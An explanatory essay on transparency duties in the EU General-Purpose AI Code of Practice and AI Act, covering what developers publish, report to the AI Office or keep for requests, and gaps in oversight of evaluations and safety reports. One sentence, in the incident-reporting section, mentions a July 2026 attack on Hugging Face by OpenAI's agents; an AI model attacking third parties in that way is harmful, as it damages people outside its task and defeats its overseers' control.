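# Transparency duties in voluntary AI codes of practice: publishing to everyone or disclosing to regulators only

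## What a code of practice is and who can receive a developer's information

An AI code of practice is a document in which developers voluntarily commit to certain practices. In codes for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), developers usually promise to disclose what their models can do, what risks they found in testing and what they did about those risks. A promise to disclose does not by itself determine who receives the information. Probably the most detailed of these codes is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or EU Code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

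Suppose a developer tests a new model before release to find out how much it would help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and the model helps more than its predecessor did. The developer can handle that result in four ways. It can publish the result, most often in a system card, a public document released with the model that covers its capabilities, tests and safeguards. It can send the result to a regulator. It can share the result with a business customer (a "downstream provider" in EU terms) that is building the model into its own product. Or it can keep the result on file and disclose it only when someone with a right to see it asks.

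Disclosure rules come in three kinds. A publication duty requires the developer to make information available to anyone, usually on a website. A reporting duty requires the developer to send information to an authority without being asked. An on-request duty requires the developer to keep information on file and hand it over when an entitled party, which may be an authority or a customer, asks for it. Several duties can apply to the same test. For example, a developer might publish a summary, report the full result to a regulator and keep the raw transcripts on file.

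### What each recipient can do with the information

Publication reaches the most readers. Academics, journalists and rival developers can compare companies' biological-weapons results and notice when a company that published such a result for its last model publishes none for the next, but they cannot make the company answer. Publication also reaches people who want to misuse the model, and a list of the steps in producing a pathogen that the model explains well would help them. Developers can redact, or remove, passages for security or commercial secrecy, but readers outside the company cannot tell whether a missing passage contained dangerous instructions or something that would embarrass the company.

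A regulator can compel a company to answer its questions. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the enforcement actions open to the Commission since 2 August 2026; the Commission can also impose fines. An official who distrusts a reassuring result can therefore demand the records behind it or arrange a new test. But when only the regulator receives the information, nobody else can catch a badly designed test that its staff miss. Officials must also keep much of what they receive confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how thoroughly they checked it. The EU's legislators seem to have worried about the AI Office's capacity too. A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, published by the Council of the EU (2026),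 adds a provision that the Office should have adequate resources, though this does not override the ordinary budget procedure.

A downstream provider, such as a company that builds a laboratory assistant on another firm's model, wants to know whether the model will answer dangerous questions about pathogens so that it can add filters or choose a different model. It may also have legal obligations for its product that it cannot meet without understanding the model. But it has less reason than a regulator to investigate risks to people other than its users, and it usually cannot inspect the developer's work beyond what its contract allows.

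Keeping the result on file is the best way to protect secrets, but it informs people least. Its value depends on somebody knowing that there is something to ask about, which is a serious limitation when nobody outside expects the result. A file does at least preserve a record. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial web edition of the EU Code, reproduces a commitment to keep superseded versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. An authority that investigates an accident three years after release can then see what the developer had written down at the time, though the developer may not have recorded the relevant information.

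### Codes that rest on a statute and pledges that stand alone

Some voluntary codes are backed by a law, and others are not. The EU Code is backed by the AI Act. Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice, which developers use to show that they meet obligations the Act already imposes. A signatory may withdraw from the EU Code at any time, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) confirms, but it will still have the same obligations under the Act. Free-standing pledges, such as those that leading developers made at the White House in 2023 and around the Seoul AI summit in 2024, have no such statute behind them. A company that abandons one may damage its reputation or lose customers, but the pledge was the only source of its commitment.

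Independent experts wrote the EU Code in a process open to companies and other interested parties. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, then confirmed that it was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose AI models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few with the most advanced models. A developer can sign a single chapter, as xAI did with safety and security, but must then find another way to show that it meets the obligations covered by the other chapters.

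When a developer signs the Code, the European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement on whether the developer adheres to it. Developers that don't sign must report to the AI Office what measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests they do this with a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that they may face more requests than signatories for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. This information goes to the AI Office, and nothing in the arrangement requires non-signatories to tell the public more.

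According to the EU Code's statement of objectives, which Zacherl reproduces, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Meeting a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the Commission has requested to help apply EU law, gives a developer a "presumption of conformity". This means that the authorities start from the position that the developer complies, so far as the standard covers the obligation concerned. Following a code creates no such presumption. Developers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but only until a harmonised standard is published.

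The legislators restated this modest status in the July 2026 amendment, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 8 July as the date of adoption and 27 July as the date of entry into force. The amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. The recital explaining the change, in the Council of the EU text, describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and granting no presumption of conformity. Article 56(6) still requires the Commission to assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, monitor how well it achieves its objectives, and publish its assessment of the code's adequacy.

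Article 53(4) still refers to developers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice", although the amendment removed the formal approval procedure. The same recital addresses this by providing that developers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. In practice, a signatory that follows the EU Code faithfully is in a strong position with the regulator, which has endorsed the Code and looks first at adherence to it. The Commission could in principle still conclude that the signatory had breached the Act.

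### The AI Act in outline

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes, beside the article, the two definitions that decide which obligations apply to whom. A general-purpose AI model is one that displays significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into a variety of downstream systems, however the developer puts it on the market. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Systemic risk is a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, and help with biological weapons is an obvious candidate. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.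 It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that use the models.

The provisions that matter for disclosure are these:

- Article 53(1)(a): the developer keeps technical documentation of the model up to date, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and provides it to the AI Office and national authorities on request.
- Article 53(1)(b): the developer makes information available to downstream providers, enough for them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations.
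- Article 53(1)(d): the developer publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.
- Article 55: the developer of a model with systemic risk also evaluates the model, assesses and mitigates the risks, protects the model against cyberattack, and reports serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Article 78: authorities keep the information that they obtain confidential.

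These obligations have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

Of the provisions in the list, only Article 53(1)(d) is a publication duty. Point (a) is explicitly an on-request duty, and the duty in Article 55 to tell the AI Office about serious incidents is a reporting duty. Point (b) is harder to classify, because the European Commission's *Article 53* does not make the customer's entitlement depend on a request. The EU Code brings it closer to an on-request duty, because signatories publish contact details that downstream providers can use to ask for the information meant for them, and answer further questions where a customer needs more. Article 53(1) also includes point (c), which requires the developer to have a copyright policy but does not mention publishing it.

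Developers are exempt from points (a) and (b) if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make public its parameters (the numbers that training produces) and information on its architecture and usage, unless the model carries systemic risk. The only disclosure duty in Article 53(1) that still applies to exempt models is publishing the training summary, presumably because the release already gives authorities and customers much of what they would otherwise have to request.

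Confidentiality under Article 78 covers trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, as well as public and national security interests and the integrity of investigations. Its purpose, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, is to secure trustful and constructive cooperation between authorities. Under the rules set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. The public should therefore not expect the AI Office to release this information later. Authorities may still issue warnings, and the Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under suitable agreements. An official who learned from a confidential test that a model was dangerous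 could thus alert others, but only without revealing the protected details.

Little of this information is published, as the example of the biological-weapons result shows. The training summary covers the content used to train the model, so it does not include the result. As an evaluation result, it belongs in the technical documentation under Article 53(1)(a), which the developer keeps until an authority asks for it. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But a worrying test score is not in itself a serious incident, so it does not trigger the article's duty to report such incidents.

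A developer that has signed the safety chapter of the EU Code puts its risk assessment into a Model Report, which covers one model's systemic risks, evaluations and safeguards, and sends it to the AI Office. Without the voluntary code, the developer would have to provide test results of this kind only on request. Signatories also agree to publish summarised versions of their Model Reports, but only "as necessary".

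## The EU documentation form: information for regulators and customers

The EU Code's Transparency Chapter covers basic facts about a model, such as its size, its training data, the computing power and energy used to train it, and what customers may do with it. Signatories record these facts in a standard form or in their own document with the same content. Each item on the form has three boxes beside it to show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, but no box for the public.

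### The three measures

Measure 1.1, in the text that Zacherl reproduces, requires a signatory to have the documentation ready when it places the model on the EU market and to update it when relevant facts change, for example with a new version of the model. The measure also includes the ten-year rule for old versions. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model, and so becomes the provider of the modified one, documents only its own changes. This spares small firms work they probably couldn't do anyway, but an official who wants the full history of such a model needs documents from two companies.

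Measure 1.2 sets out who gets the information, and downstream providers get it more easily than regulators do. The instructions on the *Model Documentation Form* say that developers should give customers the items meant for them without being asked. Customers can also request further information that they need to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to their product, or to meet their own obligations under the Act. For example, the form doesn't cover how well the model answers questions on pathogens, but the company building a laboratory assistant can ask about this if it needs the information for those purposes. The developer must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. It may still protect trade secrets and confidential business information, which leaves a lot of room for dispute over what the customer needs. A customer that suspects a breach can complain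 to the European Commission through a dedicated channel, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes.

The AI Office, by contrast, gets information only by requesting it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the Office's tasks at the time. The Office sets the deadline. National authorities send their requests through the AI Office, in particular when they are checking a high-risk product that one company has built on another's model. These conditions protect developers from speculative requests, but they also make it harder for officials to notice a problem they weren't already looking for. For example, an official who wanted to check every signatory's energy figures for anomalies would first have to show that a task under the Act strictly required the figures.

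Customers, like the authorities, must respect the confidentiality of what they learn from the form, according to the introductory note in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Transparency Chapter*. So a customer that found something worrying among the confidential items couldn't simply publish it.

Under Measure 1.3, signatories check the documentation for quality and integrity, keep it as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended alterations. They don't have to let an outsider verify it.

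The only thing signatories firmly promise to publish under this chapter is their contact details for requests. They are only "encouraged to consider" whether they can disclose some or all of the documentation to the public, so a signatory that considers this and publishes none of it has still kept its promise.

Signatories tend to be somewhat more open than other developers. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose publicly, they averaged 11.2 points more than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about what happens downstream. But the paper suggests that the EU's rules had had minimal impact by then, since the Code came out while the index was being compiled and penalties were not yet in force. More open companies may simply have been readier to sign.

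### Which recipient gets which item

The table shows some of the form's items. "Yes" means the developer has to provide the item to that recipient under the conditions of Measure 1.2.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Range only | Range only |
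| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |
| Main stages of the training process | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of source for the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
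| Checks for illegal or otherwise unsuitable data sources | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |

Customers get the information they need to build the model into a product, but little about how the developer made it. National authorities get most of what the AI Office gets, but with less precise numbers. If training took 2.4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), the AI Office would see that figure, while a national authority would see only the power of ten.

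Even the AI Office's version is brief, with a recommended length of 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process, so an official who needs the underlying records must request them as additional information. A developer may enter "N/A" for energy use if it can't estimate the figure because a supplier of computing power or hardware hasn't provided critical information, but it should then disclose what kind of information is missing.

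The form also has no field for evaluation results, even though Article 53(1)(a) includes them in the technical documentation. This gap is more serious for safety, because the result of a biological-weapons test, for example, would not appear on the form. Developers of models with systemic risk document such results under the safety chapter instead.

### Training data at three levels of detail

Suppose a developer has trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If the AI Office asks, it can see the figure 1.5 × 10¹³, with separate figures for the data used in testing and validation. The Office can also read how the developer obtained and selected the data, how it acquired the rights to third parties' data (unless the public summary already covers this), and what it did to detect child sexual abuse material, unlawfully processed personal data and identifiable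 biases.

A downstream provider learns from the form that the data are text, but not how much data there is. It also learns which of six kinds of source the data came from: web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data (which AI models generate) or data collected by other means. It gets a general description of how the developer cleaned and processed the data too, which may help it guess where the model will perform badly.

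Everyone else has to rely on the training-content summary that Article 53(1)(d) makes compulsory. In it, the developer ticks one of three size bands for text (less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion) or gives an approximate size in a different unit. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range, and the top one has no upper limit, so our developer ticks the same box as a rival with four times as much data. Maynard observes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that xAI put Grok 4.5 in the highest band for text, images, audio and video, and that these bands often group very different models together.

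But the public summary should also contain things that are not on the form. The developer has to name the large public datasets it used, its web crawlers, and the internet domains from which it took the most content. An AI Office official or a customer who wants those names has to look in the public summary. It makes sense to put them there because the summary is for readers such as newspaper publishers, who don't much care whether a model saw 15 trillion tokens or 60 trillion but do want to know whether their own websites were among the sources.

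### The Commission's template

The Commission published the template for these summaries on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the aim is to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests exercise their rights without making developers reveal trade secrets. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It has three parts: general information about the model and its data, a list of sources, and an account of how the developer respected opt-outs from data mining and removed illegal content.

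How much a developer must reveal depends on the kind of source:

- For public datasets, it names and links to each large one, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used in that medium.
- For data that it licensed from rightsholders, it states only that such licences exist and which media they cover.
- For other private datasets, it gives names only if they are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
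- For web pages that it crawled itself, it lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- For user data, it states whether it trained on them and describes the services from which they came.
- For synthetic data, it names the general-purpose models that generated them, if those are on the market.

Developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources or identify individual works. A rightsholder whose website is not on the list can ask whether the developer scraped it, but the Commission only recommends that developers answer. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether specific works were in the training data.

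The developer must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the market, both on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If the developer keeps training the model on new data that require an update, it must revise the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material.

In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the European think tank Open Future welcomed the template's scope but complained that the AI Office had reduced the level of detail. Open Future had wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. I think such figures would matter more to researchers who want to compare models than to copyright holders, who can do more with a list of domains than with an exact total.

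### What developers have published

In the first months after August 2025, few developers published a summary of their training data. Open Future, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series, all released after the duty took effect. OpenAI and Google had put only very brief descriptions of the data in their model cards.

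*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a more systematic search, made in January 2026. It found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers (Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI), and a Microsoft file on its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but wasn't presented as following it.

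To grade these five documents, the researchers broke the template down into 242 questions, scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and weighted the questions by importance. They then averaged the results into one score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether readers can access and understand it). The Swiss summary, for the Apertus models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 file got 33% and 25%. Its answer to a question about whether Microsoft had used public data was that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information.

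These scores do not establish whether a developer complied with the law. Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as compulsory to reward developers who went beyond the minimum. One person did the scoring and a second checked it. Developers with simple training data also have less to explain, so Bria AI, which trained only on licensed data, could score well with a fairly short document.

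The large developers started publishing later in 2026. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the study's authors work, has continued the count. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026), the Lab gave the summaries an average grade of around C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Its researchers had trouble finding many of the documents. OpenAI, for example, had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

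The Lab's most damaging finding is that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for them. Many developers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not the version they had used, so readers couldn't look up what was in it. The newspaper publisher would still not know whether its website was among the sources. Some developers wrote that they "may use" a certain filter, which leaves open whether they did.

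At the end of August, the AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A later tally, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. Both numbers have roughly doubled since early August. The models without a summary include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and several of Google's Gemini Flash models.

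Some of those gaps may be lawful. The Commission allows one summary to cover several models if its content would be identical for each, and the Lab describes its list as preliminary. The low grades are harder to excuse. All six OpenAI summaries the Lab has graded got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's and Meta's did no better. The top grades went mostly to small developers such as Pleias, a French company with an A+ on both measures. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories to the Code, so its summaries show that the statutory duty also applies to companies that have not signed.

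### Copyright policies and web crawlers

Signatories of the Copyright Chapter must write a single document setting out their policy for complying with EU copyright law. They don't have to publish it, but the Code encourages them to publish a summary and keep it up to date.

Signatories have to publish information about their web crawlers. Under EU law, rightsholders can reserve their works from data mining, and many do so through robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Signatories commit to publishing which crawlers they use, how these handle robots.txt, and what else they do to recognise such reservations. They must also offer rightsholders a way, such as a web feed, to be notified automatically when this information changes. They provide easily accessible information about a contact point and a complaints procedure for rightsholders.

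The difference probably reflects what rightsholders can do with the information. A website's owner needs a crawler's name to block it, but has less immediate use for a company's internal policy. The Lab criticised Mistral, a signatory, for leaving its crawlers' names out of its training summaries. The template requires the names in the summary, but omitting them there doesn't necessarily breach the Copyright Chapter, because Mistral could publish them elsewhere.

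### The open-source exemption

The Act's exemption for open-source models also applies to the Transparency Chapter, so developers who qualify need not fill in the form, keep old versions of it or answer customers' requests within 14 days. Customers lose less information this way than they would with a closed model, because anyone can download and test an open one. But they can't tell from the parameters how much energy the training took or how the developer selected the data, both of which the form covers.

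Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative therefore had to publish their summaries.

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations carries such risk. Unless the developer can rebut that presumption, it must document the model for the AI Office and downstream providers, even if the parameters are free to download. The experts who wrote the safety chapter warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. If the Commission doesn't, more open models will fall outside the exemption.

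## The EU safety reports: full text for the AI Office, a summary for the public

The safety chapter of the EU Code covers how a developer judges severe risks and what it found when it tested the model, which the documentation form leaves out. The chapter's text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides most of this information between two documents. A safety framework sets out how the company assesses and limits severe risks in general, and a Model Report covers one model. The AI Office receives both in full without having to ask, and the public may get a summary of each.

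### The safety framework

The framework defines tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. For biological weapons, one tier might cover models that explain textbook methods, and a higher tier might cover models that can guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure. The developer describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier reached so far, and explains whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to release models.

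The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the AI Act's condition for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. A framework is confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. Under Measure 1.4, the company must then give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days. The same deadline applies to every later update, which must include a changelog explaining what changed and why.

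At least once a year, the developer also assesses whether the framework is still adequate and whether the developer has followed it. The assessment lists any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. Officials would probably want to read this list, but Measure 1.4 covers only the framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to ask for it.

### The Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out what the Model Report contains:

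- Measure 7.1: what the model is, how the developer trained it, how people use it or are likely to, and how the developer intends it to behave. This includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user writes anything.
- Measure 7.2: a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, including the safety margin, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and how the company decided to go ahead.
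- Measure 7.3: the risk estimates, with and without safeguards; all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and the methods behind them; the safeguards and their limitations; and a high-level description of how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months.
- Measure 7.4: any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no outside evaluator took part.
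- Measure 7.5: anything the AI Office needs to know about changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new way of training models across many sites.

The conditions under which the justification would fail are probably the most useful part of the report for a sceptical official, because they commit the developer in advance. Suppose a developer accepts a model's biological risk because its filters block nearly all dangerous requests, and lists the failure of those filters as one of these conditions. If someone later publishes a reliable way around the filters, the developer has to update the report and can't easily argue that the filters never mattered much.

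The AI Office has also started to limit what counts as a good justification. In July 2026 it discussed the subject with the Signatory Taskforce, where it meets the companies that have signed the Code. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office accepts "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Such clauses let a developer accept a risk because other companies' models already pose it.

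For each relevant evaluation, the developer supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that officials can interpret the results independently. If a model gave dangerously useful answers in 10% of test runs, five random samples would include none of those answers about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, an official would need about 300 samples. The AI Office can ask for more than five. The developer must also include any run that materially affects understanding of the risk, but officials have to rely on the developer to recognise such runs.

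Officials may also struggle to compare companies' reports. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, developers have considerable discretion in how they evaluate and document biological risks and report them to the AI Office. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. If one developer reports a score on a set of virology questions and another reports how much faster beginners finished a laboratory task, an official can't tell which model is more dangerous. GovAI also finds that developers pay less consistent attention to arrangements such as trusted access programmes, even though these may change a model's risks.

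### When the AI Office gets the Model Report

Measure 7.7 requires developers to give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They may redact only what national security laws require, so they can't withhold trade secrets from the AI Office. A link to a public web page is enough, so publishing the whole report would also meet this duty.

A developer may send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. It must then provide an interim report without delay, with the information in Measures 7.2 and 7.5. The evaluation results come under Measure 7.3, so for up to three weeks after release officials may have the reasons for accepting the risk without the full evidence. The delay helps a company that finishes its tests shortly before a launch, but millions of people may be using the model before the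 AI Office can check those tests.

The developer has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or been involved in a serious incident. It must finish the update within a reasonable time, and before release if the reason is its own change to the model. It sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days after the update is confirmed. For each of its most capable models, the developer provides an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

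Much of this depends on the developer noticing what happens after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office also discussed, at the same July meeting, how information on real-world use could support monitoring and risk assessment. Small and medium-sized developers may give less detail in their Model Reports if they lack the capacity for more.

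### Incident reports and the file for requests

Serious incidents have their own reporting duty under Commitment 9. The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm, and counts from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
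| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer reports an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The initial report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response, and the analysis of root causes can follow. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days. It sends the reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, and keeps the documentation for at least five years.

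A company that monitors its models badly could learn of an incident late and still meet the deadline, so Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look through sources such as police reports, media coverage and social media posts. Signatories don't have to file an incident report for a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, though they may have to update the Model Report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents but may not cover future incidents.

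Measure 10.1 also requires the developer to keep information that the AI Office can request. For at least ten years after the model goes on the market, the developer must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and of how companies build the model into AI systems. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment, but need not compile them until the AI Office asks.

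### The public summary, clause by clause

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". This condition determines both whether a developer publishes and how much. A document that would interest researchers or reassure customers doesn't meet it unless somebody needs the document to deal with systemic risk. The chapter's glossary doesn't define "necessary", though it does define "appropriate".

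If the condition is met, the developer publishes a "summarised version" of its framework and Model Report, and of updates to them. The developer writes the summary and may make it as short as it likes if it covers the minimum content.

The developer may remove passages for two reasons. One is to avoid undermining its safety or security measures, for example by revealing which requests a filter fails to catch. Few people would object to that. The other is to protect sensitive commercial information, which is a much wider category. A company might argue that a poor test result is commercially sensitive because it would drive customers to a rival. Measure 10.2 doesn't require the developer to mark what it has removed or to give a reason. Only the AI Office can compare the summary with the full text, though that should discourage outright misrepresentation.

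The summary of a Model Report must describe, at a high level, both the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The developer can leave out the scores, the sample outputs, the safety margin and the conditions under which its justification would fail. The measure sets no minimum content for the summary of the framework.

The Code sets no deadline for either safety summary. A developer must normally give the AI Office its Model Report by the day of release, and must publish its summary of training data by then too, but it could publish its safety summary months later without missing any date in the Code. The condition of necessity might limit this somewhat, because a summary that people need to mitigate a risk hardly helps them after the harm is done.

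Developers don't have to publish summaries of incident reports, because Measure 10.2 covers only the framework and the Model Report. The public might still learn of an incident if it forces the developer to update the Model Report, because the developer may then have to update the public summary too. But the updated summary wouldn't necessarily have to mention the incident.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

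A developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If all its models meet this condition, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its framework either. The exemption is presumably meant to save developers from repeating the same work for every minor variant of a model.

Under Appendix 2, a reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model. Under the Code, the developer's own models are presumed to meet this condition. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable.

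The new model must then pass a comparison with the reference:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

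This works well when the reference model has a public summary, since readers can consult that instead. But a model from before July 2025 may never have had one, so a developer could release a new model without a summary by comparing it with an old model that has none. Small increases in capability might also add up. Appendix 2 doesn't appear to stop a developer from taking a model that was slightly more capable than its reference and using it as the reference for the next one, although each comparison must leave a sufficiently wide safety margin.

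Appendix 2 makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so it is also unclear whether a model must pass on every risk before its developer can skip the summary. A new model might be no better than its predecessor at biology but much better at cyberattacks. Measure 7.6 explicitly requires a model to qualify for each identified risk to be exempt from six-monthly updates, but Measure 10.2 doesn't include those words. The sensible reading is that the same rule applies, since otherwise a developer could skip the summary for a model that had become much more dangerous in one respect.

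A developer that claims the exemption must still send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model qualifies, so officials can challenge the claim. The public may not know about the claim, because Measure 10.2 does not require the developer to announce it.

### Who decides what is necessary

The developer initially decides whether a summary is necessary and doesn't need to consult the AI Office beforehand. The Office could later disagree, and the chapter's recitals require signatories to interpret their commitments in line with any guidance it gives.

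The European Commission has published such an interpretation for another part of the chapter, Commitment 8, which concerns who in a company is responsible for managing risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) considers the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding provisions and related law, and the purpose of the rule. Applying the same methods to Measure 10.2 gives a mixed result.

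The ordinary meaning of "necessary" favours developers that would rather not publish. They can argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that a shorter version wouldn't help anyone assess the risk. But the surrounding text favours publication, because an exemption for similarly safe models would have little purpose if developers didn't normally have to publish summaries for other models. The glossary also counts measures under Commitment 10, which includes publication, as ways of mitigating systemic risk.

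The chapter's purpose also gives some support to publication. Measure 3.1 calls for developers to gather information from outside the company, for instance by analysing the capabilities of other models on the market. They can do this much better if their competitors publish what they find. On balance, the Code seems to call for developers to publish a summary for any model that is materially riskier than their earlier ones. But a developer that refused would have an arguable case, at least until the AI Office or a court rejected its reading.

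Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues more broadly that developers take positions on what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. This is somewhat overstated for signatories, who must explain in the Model Report how they decided to go ahead and must keep a record of other key decisions. It is a more accurate description of what the public gets. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling developers which ones to make.

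### Findings that outside evaluators publish

The public can also learn about a model from outside evaluators. Before release, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similarly safe or safer or the signatories searched early and couldn't find any qualified evaluators. The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the Model Report. Evaluators decide whether to publish their findings, subject to any confidentiality agreements, and must agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need for their work.

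Once a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires the developer to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators also see the models' chains of thought (the reasoning some models write out before answering) where available. The developer publishes its criteria for selecting evaluators and may not train its models on the test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission.

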